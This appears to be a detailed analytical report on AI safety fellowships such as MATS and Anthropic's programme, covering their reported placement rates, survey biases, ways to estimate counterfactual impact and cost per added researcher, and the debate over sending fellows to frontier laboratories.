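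Applications for the winter intake close on 31 October, five weeks before the autumn fellowship ends, and final offers go out in late December. Autumn fellows would have to apply before finishing their projects or wait until the next window opens in March 2027.

The residency is also a poor fit for most engineers who are new to research. MATS says the Bridge track is for people who already have a track record and need to redirect it. The Anchor track is open to engineers whose work already amounts to research, such as someone who has spent years designing evaluations. After a single fellowship, the engineer in Leeds would do better to apply for an extension.

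### The published figures

| Programme and date | Reported outcome | People counted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, call for 2026 cohorts | Over 80% produced papers; over 40% joined the company | First cohort |
| Anthropic, job posting, January 2026 | Over 80% produced papers; over 40% received a full-time offer | "Previous cohorts" |
| Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Over 65% published work; over 35% joined the company to work on safety | All fellows for publications; past cohorts for jobs |
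| Astra, 2026 | Over 80% work full-time in AI safety | First cohort |
| MATS, call for summer 2026 | 80% work directly in AI safety or security; 10% co-founded active start-ups | Alumni who graduated before 2025 |
| LASR Labs, 2026 | 90% have gone on to work in AI safety or security | Alumni of previous cohorts |
| Pivotal, 2026 | Employers named, but no rate | 129 alumni of seven cohorts |
| ARENA, June 2026 | 6 of 26 had confirmed full-time safety jobs | People who completed the bootcamp |

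OpenAI has no outcomes to report yet because its pilot fellowship runs until February 2027. The rates that other programmes report do not show whether the fellowships caused the outcomes.

### Why Anthropic's rates fell

Anthropic's earliest figures are based on very few people. If the first cohort had the planned 10 to 15 fellows, "over 40%" could mean as few as five hires out of 10 or seven out of 15. In a group of 12, one more hire raises the rate by about eight percentage points.

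Anthropic's wording also changed. In an announcement that a job board reposted, Anthropic wrote that over 40% of its first cohort had joined full-time. In its job posting for the same 2026 cohorts, it wrote that over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts had received an offer. People can decline offers, so these are different measures, and the 40% figure is ambiguous unless the measure is specified.

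By autumn 2026 more than 200 people had taken part, and Anthropic reported lower rates for both publications and jobs. Growth alone could explain the fall in publications. Suppose 80% of every cohort eventually publish, but only half have done so soon after finishing. With 100 older fellows and 100 recent ones, the overall rate is

(100 × 80% + 100 × 50%) ÷ 200 = 65%

which is the rate Anthropic now reports, even though no cohort in the example did worse than another.

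MATS's 2025 survey shows how large this delay can be. Of the 73 respondents from its fourth to seventh cohorts, about 77% had published something since MATS. The rate was 36% among the 33 respondents from the eighth cohort, which had just finished the main programme or was still finishing it. The combined rate was 64%. Alumni who had published may have been more likely to respond, so these rates are probably too high, but the gap between older and newer cohorts is to be expected.

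Anthropic's fellows may also have become less productive. The term is two months shorter than the first cohort's, and a larger intake may include more people who need help. Meanwhile, the definition seems to have loosened from "produced papers" to "published work", which should have raised the rate. Separate rates for each cohort, measured 12 months after it ended, would show which explanation is right.

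Delay matters less for the hiring rate, because Anthropic counts only past cohorts. Some of those fellows may still be interviewing or finishing an extension, but the number of vacancies probably limits the rate more. A company that needs 20 safety researchers can hire half of a cohort of 40 but only a fifth of a cohort of 100. The number of people hired has risen. If 150 fellows had finished by autumn 2026, a rate of 35% would mean about 53 hires, compared with five to seven from a first cohort of the planned size.

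Anthropic says it has helped many more fellows into safety jobs elsewhere, but gives no number. Up to 65% of past fellows could be at other safety organisations, in engineering, at university or out of work. A breakdown of these outcomes would be more useful than the conversion rate to an applicant who would be happy to work anywhere in the field.

### Astra, MATS and LASR Labs

Constellation clearly defines its figure for Astra: "over 80%" of the first cohort are now in full-time safety roles. It names employers ranging from frontier laboratories to the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But the figure is old. CS@USC Newsletter's *\[PhD\] Berkeley Constellation Astra Fellowship Opportunity* (2025) carried the announcement of the second Astra cohort in September 2025, yet Constellation still quotes only the first cohort's rate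 in its calls for the cohort starting a year later. Those first alumni have had longer to find work than later fellows. Constellation also doesn't say how large the first cohort was or how many of its members it traced, so an applicant can't tell whether "over 80%" means nine people out of 11 or 50 out of 60.

MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety, but this figure covers only people who graduated before 2025. MATS states this limit in a call it sent to an academic mailing list. Its forum post for the same summer programme applies the figure to "alumni" without the limit, shortly after giving a total of 446 fellows, so a reader could easily conclude that about 357 of them have safety jobs. The cut-off is reasonable because it gives everyone at least a year to finish an extension and find work, but it excludes the most recent fellows, who are applying while employers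 ask for more experience and independence.

The count of founders has a similar difficulty because it covers "active" start-ups, and two that MATS alumni co-founded have since merged into larger organisations. Timaeus joined Resolution, and Simplex joined Astera. Depending on how they are counted, such mergers could lower the number of active start-ups even if all the researchers continued their work.

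MATS reports total publications, not the share of fellows who publish. At an earlier count, its 446 fellows had co-authored over 150 papers, and by August 2026 more than 630 fellows had co-authored over 215, or about one paper for every three fellows in both counts. The share who publish could be higher or lower than a third, because several fellows may share a paper and one may write three. Citations more than doubled between the two counts, from 7,400 to 17,000, but papers collect citations for years, so much of the increase may come from work by fellows who left long ago.

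The 2025 MATS survey has newer career figures, but they contradict each other. The survey received 123 responses, and the analysis breaks down 106 of them by cohort. In the cohort table, about 95% of these 106 respondents worked at an AI safety organisation and about 81% at a frontier laboratory (an employer could count as both). The text below the table gives a different share for safety organisations, 50% to 80% or more. The table also lists all 18 respondents from one group as working at frontier laboratories, which is hard to believe of people who had so recently been fellows. The analyst may have coded the answers wrongly, so these figures are best ignored until someone checks them against the original responses.

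LASR Labs advertises the highest rate, at 90%. The figure covers people who "have gone on to work" in safety or security, so unlike a rate based on current jobs, it could still include someone who left a safety job after six months. LASR's list of employers includes the EU's AI Act office and Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker, so the figure isn't limited to research jobs. LASR gave the same 90% in an earlier application round. The rate may have stayed the same as new cohorts finished, or LASR may have copied the sentence from one call to the next.

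Pivotal lists where its former fellows went but gives no percentage. One destination is Anthropic's fellowship, where they do safety research but will need another job after four months. Every programme therefore faces the question of whether to count former fellows who move to another fellowship as working in AI safety. Pivotal also publishes its fellows' ratings, including 8.8 out of 10 for quality, but warns that such scores are easy to game and do not measure research impact.

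### The 2024 alumni survey

MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024 and received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 78% were working on alignment. About 85 people did not reply, and the rate for all those surveyed depends on how many of them were also working on alignment.

About 56 of the 72 respondents worked on alignment. If none of the other 85 did, the rate for all alumni was

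56 ÷ 157 ≈ 36%

If all of them did, it was

(56 + 85) ÷ 157 ≈ 90%

Neither extreme is likely. If half of the missing alumni worked on alignment, the overall rate was 63%. An overall rate of 80% would require about 82% of the missing alumni to have been working on alignment, slightly more than among the people who answered.

People who have left a field are usually less willing to fill in a survey about it, so 78% was probably too high. Some successful alumni also ignore surveys because they are busy. Looking up the public profiles of the 85 alumni who didn't respond could show how much these tendencies matter. At ten minutes each, this would take one person about 14 hours. Even if that person couldn't find 20 of them, the gap between the lowest and highest possible rates would shrink from 54 percentage points to 13.

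MATS does not say in its recent calls whether the newer figure of 80% comes from a survey or a search. If it came from a survey with the same response rate, the true figure could be anywhere from about 37% to 91%. The 2024 result is mainly of historical interest because it describes people who took part when MATS had about a quarter as many alumni as it has now.

### What a comparable report would contain

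Anyone comparing two programmes needs the same five pieces of information from each:

- **Everyone admitted.** The denominator should include people who withdrew, left early or never answered a survey.
- **A fixed date.** Each cohort's results should describe the same moment, such as 12 months after the fellowship ended.
- **Job title.** A reader should be able to tell a research engineer from a policy analyst, a programme manager or a fellow on another fellowship.
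- **Employer.** Counts by employer would show how many fellows the host hired and how many went to other laboratories, non-profits, governments or universities. They would also let readers who disagree about whether a laboratory job is a success do their own sums.
- **Method.** The programme should say who collected the data, when, how many people replied and how many it looked up.

An invented cohort of 40 shows how much these choices matter. Twelve months after the programme, its members are doing the following:

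| Position after 12 months | People |
|---|---|
| Full-time safety research or engineering | 20 |
| Other full-time safety work, such as policy or grant-making | 4 |
| Extension or another fellowship | 5 |
| Doctorate on a safety topic | 3 |
| Engineering outside safety | 4 |
| Looking for work | 1 |
| Unknown | 3 |

Half of the cohort has a full-time job in safety research or engineering. Including other full-time safety jobs raises the share to 60%, or up to 68% if all three untraced alumni have such jobs too. A programme that left out the untraced alumni and counted extensions, fellowships and doctorates as safety work could truthfully advertise that 86% of the alumni it had traced were working in AI safety (32 ÷ 37).

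Extensions make it harder to choose a date for comparing outcomes across programmes. A year after the main programme ends, a MATS fellow who takes the full 12-month extension will still be in it, while an Anthropic fellow from the same season will have been employed or looking for work for most of that year. Programmes could avoid this problem by reporting outcomes at both 12 and 24 months and listing extensions separately each time.

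ARENA already comes close to this standard. On the last day of its summer 2026 course, six of its 26 participants had confirmed full-time safety jobs, six were in hiring processes, eight were applying, five planned to apply and one did not intend to work directly in AI safety. ARENA reported all five numbers rather than a single figure of 96% for participants working in the field or trying to enter it. It also disclosed that the six people with jobs had received their offers before the course began, and that two of the hiring processes came about because participants were in its London office. The report leaves out one person who quit partway through, and the last day is too early to judge anyone's career, but a second survey a year later would fix most of this at little cost.

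Small programmes that worry a job title and an employer will together identify a fellow can publish the two lists separately, and group any employer that hired only one person with similar employers. Results by previous occupation would also help engineers considering a fellowship, because none of the published rates separates former software engineers from people who arrived with a doctorate and several papers.

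## Estimating what the fellowship changed

A fellowship that admits one applicant in twenty picks the people who seem most likely to succeed, which means many of them would have found safety jobs without it. A placement rate of 80% is therefore weak evidence of what the fellowship changed. Its counterfactual effect is the difference between the fellows' outcomes and the outcomes they would have had without the fellowship. Evaluators cannot observe those hypothetical outcomes, so they estimate them from similar people who did not attend.

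Suppose 2,000 people apply for 100 places. Eighteen months later the programme looks up everyone, including 100 rejected applicants who were as strong as the fellows.

| Group | People | In safety jobs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Equally strong rejected applicants | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All rejected applicants | 1,900 | 190 | 10% |

The fellowship raised the placement rate by 20 percentage points, from 60% to 80%. About 20 of the 80 fellows who found jobs did so because of the fellowship, and the other 60 or so would have found one anyway. Comparing the fellows with all rejected applicants would give an estimate of 70 points, but most of that difference comes from selection.

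Selection has produced gaps like this in science funding. Across 14 grant programmes in Europe and North America, 26% of researchers who won an early-career grant later won a larger one, compared with 15% of those who were turned down. Among applicants close to the funding cutoff, the rates were 20% for winners and 18% for those turned down, a difference that could be chance. Most of the 11-point gap came from differences between the applicants rather than from the money.

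### What alumni think changed

The easiest way to learn about a programme's effect is to ask the people who attended. In MATS's 2025 survey, alumni named better skills more often than any other single benefit, but they named CVs, connections and references more often in total. Only 30% of the 106 people in the analysis named better skills. The analysis treats missing answers as negative, so some of the others may have skipped the question. The survey is therefore only weak evidence about how MATS helped its alumni.

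In MATS's 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. The combined figure doesn't show how many chose "probably", which is a much stronger answer than "possibly". In response to another question, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that determined to do safety research may well have found another way into it.

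Founders can sometimes give a more convincing account of what a fellowship changed, because they know what they were planning beforehand. Marius Hobbhahn says Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. Jesse Hoogland thinks something like Timaeus's research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but that MATS brought it forward by more than a year. Most fellows are less able to judge, because they know what they learned but not how an employer would have treated their application if it had not mentioned a fellowship.

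### Skill, signal and displacement

Suppose the engineer in Leeds finishes a fellowship and gets a job testing models for deception. The fellowship may have taught her to design controls and abandon weak ideas, which would make her a better researcher in any job. Or she may already have been good enough for the job, and her mentor's reference only helped an employer see it.

The reference still has some value to the field, because employers have little time to assess newcomers and a programme that has watched someone work for months saves them part of that effort. Programmes could measure the saving by asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person. But a reference does not create a job, so if the employer had one vacancy and would otherwise have hired an equally good applicant, the field gains no additional researcher. Economists call this displacement. It can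 happen even when a fellow has learned a great deal, although the employer then gets a better researcher.

The gain to the field depends on how many of the jobs would have stayed empty and how much better the fellows are than the people they displaced:

gain = extra placements × [share of jobs otherwise empty + (share otherwise filled × difference in productivity)]

Take the 20 extra placements from the earlier example. Suppose a quarter of those jobs would have stayed empty, and the fellows are 10% more productive than the people who would have filled the rest. The field then gains the equivalent of

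20 × [0.25 + (0.75 × 0.10)] = 6.5 researchers

The gain is zero if someone equally good would have filled every job, and 20 if all the jobs would have stayed empty.

The shortage of supervisors suggests that displacement is common in junior posts and less common in posts for people who can work independently. The supply of juniors is also growing. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the field's shortages, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026. Under these conditions, a fellowship adds much more to the field if it trains people to work unsupervised, produces future mentors or helps founders create jobs than if it mainly helps its fellows compete for junior posts.

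Data on displacement would have to come from employers. A programme could ask each hiring manager, within days of an offer, who else was a finalist and what the team would have done if the fellow had not applied. 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, has come closest to this. It reports 15 cases in which an organisation hired someone whom 80,000 Hours had recommended and whom the organisation was not otherwise considering.

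### Following rejected applicants

Programmes already have most of the data they need for a better estimate, because they keep the applications, and usually the scores, of people they reject. An evaluator could look up fellows and rejected applicants 18 months after the decision and count how many work full-time on safety. Public profiles and conference proceedings would supply most of this information. The evaluator should use the same search method for both groups, even if the programme knows more about its alumni. Otherwise, successful fellows will be easier to find than successful rejected applicants.

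The groups also need to be similar at the start. Matching people on application scores helps, but the formula MATS used in summer 2026 only moderately predicted whom mentors wanted. Mentors saw other things in interviews and work tests. A fellow and a rejected applicant with the same score may therefore differ in ways that affect their careers, and some of the programme's apparent effect would then still be due to selection.

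Applicants near the final cut-off are more alike. Someone who received the last offer in a stream and someone at the top of its waiting list may differ only in one mentor's opinion. LawrenceC, a forum writer, collected a senior researcher's early and later ratings of 60 junior safety researchers and found that the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. One of the two people who later did best had an early rating of "below average". Such errors make selection harder, but they help an evaluator because luck plays a large part in who gets an offer near the cut-off.

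With enough applicants, an evaluator can use a regression discontinuity design. The evaluator plots later career outcomes against application scores, fits one line to the applicants below the cut-off and another to those above it, and measures the gap between the lines at the cut-off. Applicants with higher scores should do somewhat better on either side, but there is no reason for a sudden jump at the cut-off unless the programme had an effect.

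The cut-off has to decide admission. MATS used its formula to choose who advanced to the streams, but the streams wanted almost none of the lowest scorers who advanced. People just above the formula's cut-off were therefore hardly more likely to become fellows than people just below it, so comparing them would reveal almost nothing about the fellowship's effect. An evaluator should instead use the cut-off in each stream's final ranking.

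The result would apply to applicants near the selection cutoff and might miss the programme's effect on its best fellows. Someone who selects participants for ML4Good argues that the top three in a group of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined, so a study of the fifteenth and sixteenth applicants would miss most of the benefit. But the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, and nobody knows which consideration matters more. A funder can still use an estimate at the margin to decide whether to pay for ten more places, but not to decide whether the programme should exist.

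### A lottery for the last places

Random selection removes doubt about whether the groups were similar. In summer 2026, MATS streams ranked 189 people, of whom 126 received offers. MATS could have admitted the top 66 outright and drawn lots among the other 123 for the remaining 60 offers. That would have left 63 people in the comparison group, as many as were on MATS's actual waiting list.

A MATS staff member has objected to randomising admissions. He argues that mentors are unpaid volunteers who want to choose their own fellows, and that a weaker cohort would waste the time of people who are very hard to replace. MATS's most valuable results also take 6 to 18 months to appear, which he considers a long wait if transformative AI may be only a few years away.

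A more limited lottery would address most of the complaint about mentors. Each mentor could name two applicants they would be equally happy to take for their last place, and the programme could choose one at random. Mentors with a clear favourite would not take part. The delay does not prevent MATS from studying applicants it rejected two years ago, which would not take a place from anyone.

Applicants may find a lottery unfair, especially if they suspect they were the better candidate. The programme should announce the lottery before anyone applies, and could give those who lose a letter saying they met the standard for admission. The letter might help them find work, which would slightly reduce the difference the study is meant to measure.

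Malengo, which helps Ugandan students take degrees in Germany, has run such a trial with places that are worth far more to applicants. Its early data cover 318 applicants, 157 of whom were offered support. According to *Malengo Impact Model Update, Fall 2025* (2025), the programme increased monthly income by $967 after adjusting for prices, while the control group's average income was $354. Some of the increase was Malengo's own stipend, but income from work alone rose by $843, compared with a control group average of $312. An effect this large is easy to detect with a few hundred people, but a fellowship's effect on employment is probably smaller.

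### How many people a study needs

If half of the comparison group find safety jobs, the smallest difference that a study can reliably detect is approximately

2.8 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ number of people on each side)

The 2.8 combines the usual 5% significance level with 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists.

| People on each side | Smallest reliably detectable difference |
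|---|---|
| 60 | 26 percentage points |
| 100 | 20 percentage points |
| 300 | 11 percentage points |
| 400 | 10 percentage points |

One MATS cohort could supply about 60 people on each side of the line. If the true rates were 80% and 60%, as in the earlier example, a study of that size would fail to find a significant difference about one time in three. A sceptic could then claim that the programme does nothing, even though the study was too small to show that. Five such cohorts would supply about 300 people on each side. MATS runs three a year, so it could reach that number in two years, or sooner by using rankings from past cohorts. Smaller programmes would have to pool their applicants, which gives a better estimate for fellowships in general but a less useful one for any single programme.

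Rejected applicants often attend another fellowship, which makes the effect harder to detect. MATS rejected yeedrag, who went to Astra, and Astra rejected someone who later entered MATS. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, found that over 10% had done another fellowship afterwards. If half of the waiting list attends an equally good programme elsewhere, a true effect of 20 points shrinks to 10 in the data, and the study needs about 400 people in each group. The smaller figure measures what one programme adds over the alternatives, which may be what a funder choosing between MATS and Astra wants to know. Someone asking whether the field needs fellowships at all would want the 20-point effect of attending a fellowship rather than none.

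Evaluators should publish their definition of success before looking at any outcomes, because the number of people counted as "working in AI safety" can vary greatly with the definition. The people who classify applicants' jobs should not know who was admitted. Programmes scored applicants to choose fellows, so they may need applicants' consent, or another lawful basis, to use the scores for research. Adding a consent tick-box to the next application form would prevent this problem for future applicants.

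### What AI safety programmes have published

No AI safety fellowship appears to have published a comparison of this kind. An evaluation specialist audited 17 talent programmes, including MATS, Astra and the Anthropic Fellows Program, and found that none had reported on a comparison group, followed up rejected applicants or randomised admission. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one published a full cost per outcome.

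ML4Good has gone further than most. After the audit appeared, it published an assessment it had previously used in a funding application. It had set its measures of success before surveying alumni, and it reported the response rate, an estimate for people who did not reply and the full cost of each outcome. The assessment had no comparison group, but ML4Good says it will aim to follow rejected applicants from its next cohort. AI Safety Camp, despite its small budget, commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The assessors warned that the camp attracted people who were already interested, so participants who seemed to move suddenly into safety research might not have needed it.

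Larger data sets have the same gap. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* gives a preliminary estimate that around 80% of alumni still work in AI safety, and its compiler asked for collaborators to study what would have happened without the fellowships. The estimate is similar to the rates that programmes advertise, which is some reassurance that they are not inventing their figures, but it doesn't show how much the fellowships affected alumni's careers.

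Funders may know more than they publish. MATS says that Coefficient Giving has done several detailed investigations of MATS's impact and kept them private. Outsiders can't tell whether those investigations included rejected applicants. In a review of its grants to career programmes, including some outside AI safety, Coefficient Giving estimated that each dollar would produce about $5,500 of social benefit, but called the numbers early and uncertain. It also found that grant applicants tracked their outcomes in widely different ways, and said it was considering a project to set clearer standards. A funder could achieve more by requiring large grantees to follow up rejected fellowship applicants, and paying for that work.

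MATS makes another argument for its value that does not depend on a study. It selects the strongest applicants it can find, who would presumably go straight to a safety job if a good one were available. Their decision to attend does suggest that they expect to benefit, but they could be wrong, or they could benefit by getting a job that would otherwise have gone to someone equally capable. MATS also says its main goal is to speed people's entry into the field, not to recruit only those who would never have entered it. An evaluator can test whether it speeds entry by comparing how long fellows and waitlisted applicants take to start their first safety job.

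### What near-misses showed in American science

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds postdoctoral fellowships in which new scientists work under an established researcher. Reviewers score the applications, and NIH funds mostly those with the best scores. *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) studied all applications from 1980 to 2000. It compared funded and unfunded applicants in an ordinary regression and used a regression discontinuity design at the funding line.

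Both methods gave an estimate of about one additional publication over the following five years, an increase of 20%. Unsuccessful applicants therefore published about five papers each in that time. An evaluator who counted only award-holders' publications would have found about six each and might have credited the fellowship with all of them.

A larger award did not have a larger effect on the number of papers. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011), a companion study of standard NIH research grants worth roughly $1.7 million each, again found only one additional publication. This is probably because established scientists who are turned down for one grant can often find another. New postdoctoral researchers have fewer alternatives, and engineers with no research record have fewer still, so a fellowship might change their careers more.

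These results do not estimate the effect of AI safety fellowships. A postdoctoral award lasts longer than a fellowship and goes to people who have finished a doctorate, and a count of papers does not show whether someone changed fields. NIH staff also have some discretion over which applications to fund, so a score just above the line does not guarantee an award, and analysts have to allow for exceptions. A study of MATS would have a similar complication when people on the waiting list later receive a place.

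In the 14-programme comparison of grant applicants, an applicant of average quality had a 36% chance of applying for funding again within five years after winning, and a 29% chance after losing. Reviewers did not consistently give previous winners better scores, so much of the winners' advantage in later funding came from continuing to apply. If rejection from a fellowship discourages capable engineers in the same way, some of the gap between fellows and near-misses is due to the harm done by rejection, and better letters to rejected applicants could reduce that harm at very little cost.

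### Cost per additional researcher

A funder can calculate the cost of one additional researcher by dividing the cost per fellow by the increase in the placement rate. One Anthropic fellow costs about $125,000 in stipend and compute. If the fellowship raises the chance of a safety job by 20 percentage points, each additional placement costs

$125,000 ÷ 0.20 = $625,000

The final column below also allows for displacement, using the earlier example in which 20 extra placements were worth 6.5 researchers to the field.

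| Assumed increase in placement rate | Cost per additional placement | Cost after displacement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | $2.5 million | $7.7 million |
| 10 points | $1.25 million | $3.8 million |
| 20 points | $625,000 | $1.9 million |
| 40 points | $313,000 | $960,000 |
| 80 points (no fellow would otherwise have found a job) | $156,000 | $480,000 |

A funder who treats an 80% placement rate as the programme's effect would put the cost per additional placement at $156,000. If the real effect is 20 percentage points, that is a quarter of the true cost. Halving the stipend would change the estimate far less than changing the assumed effect from 5 points to 40.

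A small study would narrow the range only a little. With 60 people in each group and placement rates of 80% and 60%, the 95% confidence interval for the effect would run from about 4 to 36 points, and the cost per additional placement could be from about $350,000 to $3.1 million. With 300 people in each group, the cost range would be roughly $460,000 to $980,000, narrow enough to compare the fellowship with other uses of the money.

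Adding one more fellow can cost well below the average per fellow, because the programme already has an office and an admissions process. A commenter on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* estimated the cost of one more place at MATS at $20,000 to $25,000. This looks too low for a technical fellow today, since the stipend and maximum compute budget alone come to $67,200. Funders should use the cost of an extra fellow when they consider enlarging a cohort, and the full cost, including staff and mentors' time, when they decide whether to support the programme.

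Placement counts also don't measure how much sooner fellows start. Suppose a cohort of 100 costs $12.5 million and leads to 80 placements. Of those placed, 20 are additional researchers who stay for five years each, and another 30 would have entered the field anyway but start six months sooner. Before subtracting displacement, the programme adds 115 years of research at about $109,000 a year. If it instead produced no additional researchers and brought all 80 placements forward by six months, it would add only 40 years, at $312,500 each. Someone who expects the next two years to matter most for AI safety might still prefer the earlier start.

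An older set of models, built for the Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building non-profit, measured benefits in "quality-adjusted research years", which give more weight to a year of more valuable work. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* applied these models to an undergraduate course, a university student group, research stipends and a fellowship mainly about rationality. The modellers intended the results to support decisions, not determine them. One reader asked which inputs came from evidence and which from the modellers' own views. Any funder should ask the same about the assumed effect of a fellowship, since no programme has yet published a measured one.

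## The dispute over training people for frontier laboratories

Cost estimates for fellowships usually count a safety job at a frontier laboratory as a benefit. Some people in the field count it as a loss, because these laboratories also build the systems that safety researchers worry about. If this view is right, a fellowship could place 80% of its fellows and still do harm. The argument also applies to non-profit programmes, not only company ones. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows which employers they wanted at a career fair, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI ranked highest.

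### Why send people to laboratories

Neel Nanda defended the fellows' preference in the discussion that followed, acknowledging that his job at Google DeepMind made him biased. He argued that whoever builds AI as capable as people will need an excellent safety team, and that some safety research requires direct access to the newest models. He also expected newcomers to learn engineering better at a laboratory than elsewhere. Many of the fellows' preferences followed from their research topics. In that cohort, 44% worked on interpretability, where laboratories had some of the best teams, and only 18% worked on evaluations and demonstrations, where METR and the government institutes were hiring.

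A laboratory can also use a fellow's work directly. Anthropic credits one fellow's method for blocking jailbreaks as a key component of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, the stricter protections it applies to models that could help someone do serious harm. An independent researcher might have invented the same method, but would then have had to persuade the company to try it, which a fellow's mentor on the staff can do from inside. Anthropic's announcement names no other fellow's project as part of a safeguard in use, and this one example does not show how often fellows' work reaches a product.

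Laboratories also have many of the jobs. Anthropic has hired over a third of its past fellows, and one of its researchers wrote in 2025 that the fellowship, alongside MATS, was probably the company's main source of recruits for safety roles. Laboratories will keep hiring regardless of what non-profit programmes do. If fellows stay away, the posts may go to engineers who have thought less about safety and would be slower to object to a premature release.

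### What critics object to

Akash, a commenter who works on AI policy, thought most MATS fellows would do more good at a government institute, at METR or in a new organisation, because laboratories already attract excellent applicants and can pay far more than governments, so one more candidate adds less there. Akash was also not satisfied with Nanda's explanation about research topics, because MATS chooses both mentors and fellows, and people who want laboratory jobs may pick the topics that laboratories study. MATS answered that governance mentors were hard to find. It had approached seven for summer 2023, and only one was interested. For the following summer and winter it contacted 25 researchers, and seven more came forward.

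The objection is stronger when donors pay for the training. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, published the essay *AI safety undervalues founders* in 2025, and a reader asked why scarce charitable money should make recruitment easier for extremely rich companies. If a laboratory would otherwise have hired an equally good applicant, the charity has mostly saved it some training costs. Anthropic's fellowship avoids this problem because the company pays for it.

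A company that chooses the research topics influences even the fellows it never hires. Anthropic's research priorities include misbehaviour by its own models, but a mentor there is unlikely to propose studying whether the company should delay its next model. Fellows who hope for a job offer also have a reason not to criticise the company publicly. In *What just happened?*, a critic of the wider safety community complains that it rarely criticised AI companies until recently. Comparing what former fellows and other safety researchers publish about laboratories would show whether fellowships add to this reluctance.

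Companies may also gain a better reputation than they deserve. OpenAI described its fellowship as a pilot to "support independent safety and alignment research and develop the next generation of talent". According to The Next Web, Ronan Farrow pointed out on social media that the announcement came hours after the *New Yorker* published an investigation he had co-written. He and his colleague had asked to speak to OpenAI's researchers on existential safety, and a company representative had replied that this was "not, like, a thing".

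OpenAI's record is a better argument against its fellowship than the timing is. In mid-2023 the company promised its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power over four years, then dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team that October and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Outside fellows with API credits can't replace such teams, because they can't examine an unreleased model or argue in a meeting for delaying it. Their research may still be good, and OpenAI did not claim that they would replace anyone. Leike has since endorsed Anthropic's fellowship, so he evidently doesn't object to laboratory ties in general.

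### How many former fellows work on capabilities

Some alumni take jobs in capabilities, the work of making AI models more powerful. In MATS's 2024 analysis, three of the 72 alumni who answered its survey (about 4%) described such work, but only one (1.4%) gave it as their current occupation.

Other estimates vary. Kidd put the share of MATS alumni working on capabilities at frontier laboratories at about 2% in 2025. In 2026, someone from MATS gave a different figure in a reply to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving. Another estimate came from a search of more than 600 fellows' public profiles.

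| Estimate | Share in capabilities | People counted |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, spring 2024 | 3.7% | Alumni who had answered a survey |
| MATS analysis, 2024 | 4% described such work; 1.4% currently did it | 72 survey respondents |
| Kidd, 2025 | About 2%, at frontier laboratories | MATS alumni |
| Reply from MATS, 2026 | One for every eight in safety | MATS alumni |
| Profile search | 4.5% at frontier laboratories but not clearly on a safety team | Fellows from nine programmes |

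If 80% of MATS alumni work in safety, a ratio of eight to one means that 10% work on capabilities, five times Kidd's estimate. Different definitions may explain the gap, since Kidd counted only frontier laboratories and the ratio may cover any company that develops AI. The survey figures for capabilities work are probably too low, because alumni who joined capabilities teams have little reason to answer a safety programme's questions. If 10% of the alumni who did not reply in 2024 were working on capabilities, the overall share would be about 7%.

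A reader of the Coefficient Giving essay used invented numbers to argue that even a much higher share would be acceptable. In the example, the world has 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each group, which improves the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. The person from MATS went further and guessed that one new safety researcher makes up for about 100 new capabilities researchers. Nobody in the exchange offered a measurement to support this. A better ratio would also do little good if the extra capabilities researchers sped up development enough that dangerous systems arrived before the safety researchers had finished their work.

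The dispute depends more on how people judge safety work inside companies than on exactly how many alumni work on capabilities. Kidd says that 22% of alumni do safety work at for-profit companies, which may include start-ups as well as frontier laboratories. Of every 100 alumni, another 58 have safety jobs elsewhere and two work on capabilities at frontier laboratories. Someone who thinks company safety work helps would count 80 useful careers and two harmful ones, while someone who thinks it mainly helps companies build more powerful models would count 58 useful and 24 harmful. Finding out what the 22 do would narrow this disagreement more than a more accurate count of those working on capabilities.

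Even a single project can be hard to classify. One critic objected that a project by Anthropic fellows was basically a way for AI to help train better AI. Someone replied that it would be fine if one in six fellowship projects ended up outside safety and another one in six served both safety and capabilities.

Programmes also have little control over what people do later. In a reply to Kidd, a former helper at workshops run for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, described their clearest success, a participant who arrived uninterested in safety and left planning to work on it. A few months later, the participant resigned to work on capabilities at OpenAI. MATS knows of an alumnus who moved the other way, joining a laboratory's capabilities team and transferring to safety as soon as possible.

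### Prestige and the mission

Kidd's essay argued that the field should grow much faster, and that programmes could protect quality by keeping their standards high. His main critic, Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the LessWrong forum, thought this would fail. He argued that as a programme becomes prestigious, more people apply because it leads to well-paid jobs, and they learn to imitate what selectors reward, so selectors can learn less from their applications. Laboratories also have the most money to hire people, which pushes programmes to produce good machine-learning staff. Habryka thought the typical MATS fellow had become worse over several cohorts. He claimed that by the end of the programme, half of fellows could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival).

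Kidd disagreed. MATS's acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, and he said that mentor ratings, placements and coding scores had all risen. He accepted that more mentors now care mainly about how well fellows carry out research, and less about their knowledge of AI safety strategy. He called this "a feature, not a bug". Fellows had shown little interest in the strategy workshops that MATS had tried, and many good mentors thought people could learn strategy on the job.

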